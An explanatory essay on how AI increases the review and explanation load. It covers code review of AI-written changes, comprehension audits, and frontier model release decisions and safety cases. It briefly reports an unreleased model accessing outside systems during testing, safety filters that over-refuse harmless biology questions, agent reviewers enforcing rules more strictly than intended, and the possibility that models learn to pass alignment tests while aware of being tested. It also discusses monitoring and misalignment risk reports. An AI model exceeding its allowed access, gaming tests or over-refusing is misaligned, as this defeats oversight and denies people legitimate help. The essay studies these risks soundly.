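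Accepting this answer also means accepting that people would depend on AI whenever they needed a slightly different result. Alpöge's theorem covers the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions, but number theorists study many similar functions, and they can't tell from the theorem's statement whether the proof would work for any of them. A mathematician who understood the proof could try to adapt it, while one who knew only the statement would have to ask an AI system for another proof. If the system failed, she couldn't tell whether the problem was impossible or the system had missed something.

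## AI-written code: short explanations, too many approvals

A software team has to accept or reject every proposed change to its program, whereas a mathematician can leave a theorem unread until she needs it. Programmers call a proposed change a *pull request*. Usually someone other than its author reviews it, asks for corrections and approves it, and the team then *merges* it into the shared code. Explaining why a change should be accepted often takes only a few reasons. But as AI writes more code, more changes await a decision, so reviewers have more work even if each explanation stays the same size.

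### How much code reviewers receive

AI writes most of the new code at the leading AI developers. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. At Google, the share was 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite an interview in which Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave a figure of 80%. The share is probably lower elsewhere. In a survey by the company Sonar, technology professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

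The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company says human review has become a bottleneck.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests had reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so most others have probably seen smaller increases. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers,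 sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Half of them said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25%.

### Twenty hours of six-minute decisions

Imagine a reviewer who has to approve 200 changes a day. One of them adds discount codes to an online shop. She needs to know whether the shop wants discount codes, whether the program calculates them correctly, and whether the change breaks anything else. If each of these three considerations takes two minutes, she can decide in six minutes. If the other changes are similar, her day looks like this:

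200 approvals × 3 considerations × 2 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours

Every explanation is small and the day is impossible. Even with a single consideration per change, she would need six hours and 40 minutes.

Few reviewers face 200 changes a day yet. A reviewer would get that many if she alone reviewed the work of 40 developers who each submitted five a day. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, where the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Eight hours a week is enough for 80 six-minute reviews, or 16 per working day.

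Two minutes per consideration may also be too little. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that the length of an AI system's answer doesn't show how long it will take to check, because a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. Whether a fix breaks anything else is a single consideration, but checking it can take hours. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but caused a new fault in the way nearly everyone viewed their email, which the team noticed only after merging the fix.

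Reviewers have adapted partly by focusing more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted this way, and 14% disagreed. That fits the hope that a few considerations are enough for a decision. However, 47% said that their reviews more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted than before AI, while 19% said this happened less often.

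### Comments on open-source code

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of strained attention in open-source AI projects, where code and reviews are public. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026 across 2,135 projects from 224 organisations. Each quarter had 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%. By the end, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use, which is a minimum because many tools leave none.

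They counted the comments human reviewers left on specific lines and divided by the number of lines in the human-reviewed changes.

| Merged changes | Share reviewed by a human, early 2024 → June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 → June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% → 79% | 4.0 → 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | none detected → 71% | none detected → 1.4 |
| Very high-volume accounts | 49% → 20% | 1.8 → 0.8 |

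The bottom row covers 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them fleet operators and describe them as using automation, but they selected the accounts by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the changes. Among projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so most of the apparent drop in the accounts' review rate comes from other projects entering the sample.

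Comments per line fell mostly because changes got longer. For changes with no detected AI use, the figures imply an average length of about 370 lines in early 2024 and 600 in June 2026. The average reviewed change received about 1.45 comments in the earlier period and 1.1 in the later one, a drop of only a quarter. Changes with detected AI use also received 1.1 comments each, but fewer per line because they were longer still.

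This pattern is hard to interpret because comments per line should fall as changes grow if reviewers are skimming, but also if accepting a change really depends on about three considerations, whether it has 370 lines or 600, and reviewers are as careful as ever. A comment count also misses reviewers who read carefully and find nothing to say, and an AI reviewer may have removed the small faults before a person looked. Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures as a reason to investigate, and say that a steady rate would not prove good understanding either.

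Studies of companies have found that reviewers comment more on AI-written changes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found in data from 718 firms that AI agents led to longer reviews with more comments and more requests for revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. Reviewers may spend more effort on some changes and none on others. At the company that He and colleagues studied, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones, but the share of all changes with any written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

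### A hundred minutes of research with AI

The problem may extend beyond code. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), 12 researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper using whatever AI tools they liked. A silent observer in each team noted what people did with the AI's output. In 33 logged interactions, the researchers accepted the output unchanged once and modified it five times. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

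All three teams said they could not keep up with the material, and one stopped using AI to design its experiment after about half an hour. Yet the 33 interactions averaged only 11 per team. At six minutes each, those 11 would have taken 66 of the 400 minutes that a team's four members had between them. Perhaps judging a piece of research takes far longer than six minutes, or perhaps people made decisions privately that the observers missed. With 12 participants and no comparison group, the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from that of a very tight deadline.

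### Reviewing only the risky changes

If the reviewer with 200 changes read only the 20 riskiest, she would finish in two hours but would not see whether the other 180 were needed. One developer told Newman and colleagues that AI often adds code for situations that may never arise, and that someone then has to maintain it. Each addition is too minor to be among the 20 riskiest, but hundreds of them could make a program much harder to change.

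She also needs a way to tell which changes are risky. Reviewers used to rely partly on the author's record, giving less scrutiny to someone whose code usually worked. One interviewee said this no longer helps, because he can't tell how closely the author has looked at what the AI wrote. He now treats every change as if an intern had written it. Rating changes by their purpose could fail too, since the faulty email fix would have looked like a routine repair.

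Developers told Newman and colleagues that setting priorities helps, but the researchers did not measure how many faults got through.

### Letting another AI read first

An AI system can summarise or review a change before a person reviews it. If this cut the reviewer's time to one minute per change, she could get through all 200 in three hours and 20 minutes. But she would be relying on the summary to include everything that mattered, and could not easily notice an omission.

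Of the surveyed developers who had used AI in reviewing, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than developers who hadn't used it, probably because those with the most to review are the most likely to seek help. More than half said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

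When Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, it found that an automated AI review of every change would have caught about a third of them. People had missed all of these bugs, so AI review is a valuable addition to human review. It is less reassuring as a replacement, because about two-thirds of the bugs would still have got through.

Some teams already use AI review in place of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of AI agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects had either no recorded review or reviews only from other agents, though people may have looked without commenting. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that teams merged 45% of agent-written changes reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. People may choose to review the more promising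 changes themselves, so the gap doesn't show that AI reviews are worse.

In the survey Kerner describes, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. An agent that misunderstood the task when writing the code may misunderstand it again when reviewing. Ten such reviews could agree and be wrong for the same reason, as with the laboratory tests that shared a contaminated sample.

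### Auditing a sample of what people understand

Someone who reviewed a random 20 of the 200 changes would also finish in two hours. She would have only a one-in-ten chance of seeing any particular bad change, but she could learn whether bad changes were common.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking people's understanding of the code by sampling. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors working inside an AI company choose one piece of work, such as a new way of training a model, which may include many pull requests. The auditors study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people have to explain what they built, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what their experiments found, without asking an AI system for the answers. At least one of them must be able to answer for each important aspect. They don't have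 to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

The auditors then grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must hold back every system that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything.

An invented example in the paper shows why a short explanation might not satisfy the auditors. A team has built a program that runs many experiments, scores the resulting models and automatically passes on the best one. The team leader describes the design correctly, but when asked about experiments that stop early, he says the program excludes them. It actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the others, so an unfinished experiment could win. The team fails the audit. The leader's short description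 was accurate but left out the most important fact for deciding whether to trust the program's choice.

If a fraction *f* of all work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. When 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. When only 1% would fail, it needs about 230 audits even for a 90% chance. Audits are therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one dangerous mistake.

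Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot with at least 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Staff get short notice of the meeting because they might otherwise cram for it. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access might hesitate to fail anyone, so Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory audits by outsiders the company doesn't choose a strong safeguard. A pass doesn't mean the work is correct. In another of their examples, an engineer can't justify discarding an odd test result, but his team passes because he knows what he did and admits the gap.

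### One rule in place of 150 decisions

A team can also decide once how to treat a whole class of changes. Suppose the online shop automatically approves any change that is under 50 lines, passes all its tests and doesn't touch payments or passwords. If 150 of the 200 daily changes qualify, the rule saves 15 hours of reading a day, or $1,500 a day at $100 an hour.

Some faults will get through under the rule. If a fault that a reviewer would have caught costs the shop $5,000 on average, the rule pays for itself as long as fewer than one in 500 of the approved changes contains such a fault. The case for the rule therefore depends on how much time it saves, how often it lets a fault through and what a fault costs. That is no more explanation than the discount codes needed, and it settles 150 decisions a day. But it leaves out everything specific to each change, including whether anyone wanted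 it.

The rule is likely to grow. After a 12-line change deletes some customer records, the team will add a clause about deleting data, and it will add others after later incidents. With ten yes-or-no conditions, a rule can distinguish 1,024 kinds of change. Newman and colleagues found something similar in the written instructions that teams give their AI reviewers. Of the developers they asked, 55% had added their team's or project's expectations, and 25% had added lessons from human reviews. One interviewee complained that agents then enforced decisions more strictly than anyone had intended.

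So some of the complexity moves into the policy, but people deal with it far less often. If the shop's rule grew to 60 considerations, its keeper could review them all in two hours whenever she revised it, compared with 15 hours of reading every day. Anyone who asked why a particular change was approved would need only the clauses that applied to it.

This saving is less certain when changes interact. One small change might write customers' addresses to a log file, and another might let outside contractors read that file. Each satisfies the original rule, but together they expose the addresses. A person who reviewed both might notice, but the rule applies to each change separately. Whoever maintains the rule could add a clause about log files, but she can't write one for every pair of changes that might combine badly.

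The best evidence on such rules comes from He and colleagues. Towards the end of their study, the company began reviewing some changes with AI and approving them automatically. By then the share of changes that received any human review had fallen from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure would not reveal unnoticed faults or code that was becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read.

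The shop would struggle to check by sampling whether its rule was worth keeping. A reviewer who read ten of the automatically approved changes each day would see 200 in a month of 20 working days. At the break-even rate of one fault in 500, she would have only a 33% chance of finding a fault. Over the same month the shop would approve 3,000 changes under the rule, and about six faults would reach customers. The shop would probably learn the true rate from those faults, if someone traced each one back to the change that caused it.

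## Releasing an AI model: what happens when the one decisive reason weakens

The online shop approved thousands of small changes a month under one rule. An AI company decides far less often whether to release a model, but a single mistake could harm people all over the world. The company can release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with different safeguards.

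Restrictions like these also affect people with harmless questions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that an earlier version passed a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to an older model.

### From 120 pages to 319

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a new model, covering its abilities, test results and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, in May 2025, had about 120 pages, and its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, had 319. The cards don't get longer every time. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, puts the September one at somewhat over 200 pages. But new cards now appear every few months, and Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports. The August 2026 risk report has 186 pages. At two minutes a page, reading it and the June card would take almost 17 hours.

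The formal rules for release are much shorter. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the next level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A release decision therefore needs at most six answers. For each kind, the company asks whether the model has reached the High level and, if so, whether the safeguards are sufficient.

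If the model is below High in all three areas, three considerations explain why OpenAI can release it. If it reaches High in any area, the explanation is less complete than it looks. "The risks are sufficiently minimized" is a conclusion, much like "the benefits outweigh the harms" in the aspirin decision, and a reader who wants the reasons still has to ask what made the safeguards sufficient.

### The inability argument

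A model that cannot cause a given harm is acceptable as far as that harm is concerned. This is the *inability argument*. To make it, a developer names a harm, works out which abilities a model would need to cause it, and tests for them while trying hard to bring out the model's best performance. If the model still falls well short at an essential step, the developer can ignore almost everything else when assessing that harm, because dishonesty, weak filters or theft would not give the model the missing ability.

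We can write the chance of the harm as a product of three factors:

chance that the model is able to cause it × chance that the model or a user then attempts it × chance that the safeguards fail to stop the attempt

Suppose a developer will accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the chance that the model can cause the harm is 1 in 100,000. Even if the other two factors were both 100%, the risk would be a tenth of what the developer accepts. Hundreds of test results about the model's behaviour and its safeguards would then not affect the decision.

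The argument has weak points even when a model's abilities are low. It covers only the harms somebody thought to name. Testers may also underestimate the model, and users may give it tools after release that the testers never tried.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developers don't want. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In March 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reached nearly the same conclusion about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic had raised its own rating from very low to low (*Risk Report*, 2026).

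Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training, which is meant to give models the aims their developers intend. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

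A reader can consistently accept the verdict while rejecting much of the case for it, because the inability argument needs so little support from the rest. But since the verdict depends mainly on that argument, it would be in doubt if the models became more capable and nothing else improved.

The doubt about detection limits how much anyone should learn from the rating. Suppose Anthropic's methods rate the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low, and 60% of the time when it is higher. Someone who was 80% sure that the risk was low should be only 86% sure after seeing a "low" rating. A longer report from the same methods wouldn't necessarily change this.

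Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR says it made only minor changes and kept all its conclusions.

In the March review, METR had relied partly on a different kind of evidence. Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident otherwise. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet. A few weeks without an incident also reveal little about the risk of rare disasters. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, there would be a 99.9% chance of six weeks passing without one.

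### An estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

The inability argument weakens as models improve. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If causing some harm required 400 hours of skilled work, public models would reach that time horizon in about 14 months at that rate.

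We don't know how many hours correspond to a real harm, so this is only a rough guide to how fast a comfortable margin can disappear. Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which shrinks the margin further.

One of Anthropic's own thresholds, for how much AI speeds up its research, illustrates a thin margin. The company tracks this because faster research could produce dangerous abilities before safeguards are ready. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator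 implied a speed-up of 1.97.

If the typical error were 0.2, an estimate of 1.97 would leave a 44% chance that the true figure was above the threshold of 2, while an estimate of 1.5 would leave a chance of less than 1%. Someone could therefore ignore most questions about how Anthropic measured the speed-up if the estimate were 1.5, but at 1.97 the answer to almost any of them could determine which side of the threshold the company is on.

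METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### When everything else starts to matter

In September 2026 OpenAI could no longer justify a release by pointing to what the model couldn't do in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announces that Astra is the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to show that its safeguards against misuse were strong enough and that the model itself was safe.

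The product of three factors shows why these questions become important at the same time. The table uses invented figures and the earlier tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that the model is able | Chance of an attempt | Chance that safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Certain | Certain | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
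| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the second row, the safeguards are just good enough for the developer to release the model. In the third, new tests have shown that an attempt is ten times as likely, so the same safeguards are no longer good enough. They would have to become ten times as reliable to make up for it, as in the last row. Whether a safeguard that fails one time in 50 is adequate therefore depends on what the tests of the model's behaviour found.

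Higher standards also require more evidence. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than one time in 50, a developer needs about 150 tests in a row without a failure. For less than one time in 500, the developer needs about 1,500. The tests count only if they resemble the conditions in which the safeguard will be used.

Safeguards also depend on one another. A filter that refuses dangerous requests protects the public only while the company controls the model, because anyone who stole a copy could run it without the filter. Good results for the filter are therefore much less reassuring if the company's security is poor. Similarly, monitoring and alignment each matter more when the other is uncertain or absent.

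*Anthropic Risk Report*, by Mowshowitz, describes two lapses of this sort. Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and separately, agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. The first lapse could make a harmful attempt more likely, and the second could make one harder to stop. Neither would matter much if the model couldn't do serious damage. If it could, and one lapse doubled the chance of an attempt while the other doubled the chance that an attempt succeeded, the risk would quadruple. Someone who reviewed each lapse separately would therefore underestimate the problem.

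### Eight claims in place of one

Developers have begun to set out these longer explanations as *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Because the claim is limited to that context, an argument for releasing a model to a few hundred vetted researchers doesn't show that it would be safe to release to everyone.

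*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers could use such arguments to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

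Anthropic's August report gives an idea of how long such an argument can be. Its case on misalignment consists of eight claims, which in simplified form are:

- The models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
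- Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts should do little harm.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
- They are somewhat likely to prevent one from unnoticed general misalignment.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
- The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

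The case takes up about 40 pages. Two of the claims have four supporting claims each, so a reader checking the argument at its most detailed level would have 14 claims to judge, far fewer than the hundreds of results behind it. An explanation that grows from one consideration to 14 is much longer, but a person can still follow it.

It is harder to judge how far the claims support one another. Anthropic concludes that unnoticed general misalignment is "very unlikely" from four arguments that each make it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This can be sound if the arguments are independent. If the odds of misalignment start even and each argument divides them by three, the four together bring them to 81 to 1 against, or a chance of about 1.2%. But if all four share a weakness, together they may be no stronger than one, which would leave a chance of 25%.

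Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. If it has, Anthropic's good experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones could both be misleading. Anthropic itself lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its case.

OpenAI's explanation also changes as a model moves towards release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, summarises the three stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*: research, use by staff and use by the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI can withhold it if the evidence is insufficient. During research, the company relies mainly on containing and monitoring the model, because it can't yet count on alignment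 alone. Once the public can use the model, the company has to rely more on alignment and safeguards on use. Doubts about a model's alignment may therefore be tolerable at one stage and a reason to stop at the next.

Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Most people would never read these extra documents, but a company's directors or a regulator can't rely on 14 short claims unless someone independent has been able to examine the evidence behind each one.

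### Keeping the explanation short with a hard limit

Companies could also avoid the long argument by agreeing not to build or release models above a fixed level of capability. "This model is below the limit" would then again be a nearly complete explanation. A limit is easier to enforce than a judgement about 14 claims, and it makes it harder for a company under commercial pressure to talk itself into a release.

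OpenAI has proposed something close to this. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to pass each limit only after showing that adequate safeguards are in place. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would show that it was ready to pass that limit. The explanation would be short for a developer that stayed within the limit, but one that wanted to go beyond it would need something like a safety case.

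A limit that nobody may pass would keep the explanation short permanently, but it would also block every safe model above it. If nine out of ten of those models would have been safe to release, the limit is worth having only if one bad release does more than nine times as much harm as one safe release does good. This is easy to believe for a harm that could kill millions of people, but it may not be for fraud or bad medical advice. A single limit for both kinds of harm would be too strict for the lesser or too lax for the greater.

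Somebody has to justify the limit, but only once, as with the shop's rule for approving code. Measuring capability is a more persistent problem, because a developer with an estimate of 1.97 and a limit of 2 would have a strong interest in disputing small differences in the estimate.

Companies can also change their own rules when the rules become inconvenient. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a charge by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's latest safety policy abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, even if others didn't slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a rule turns out to be badly designed, but outsiders have less reason to trust a one-line explanation based on a rule the company can rewrite.

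OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, which it acknowledged was out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It did so after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing. A rule covering only releases would not have applied to that model.
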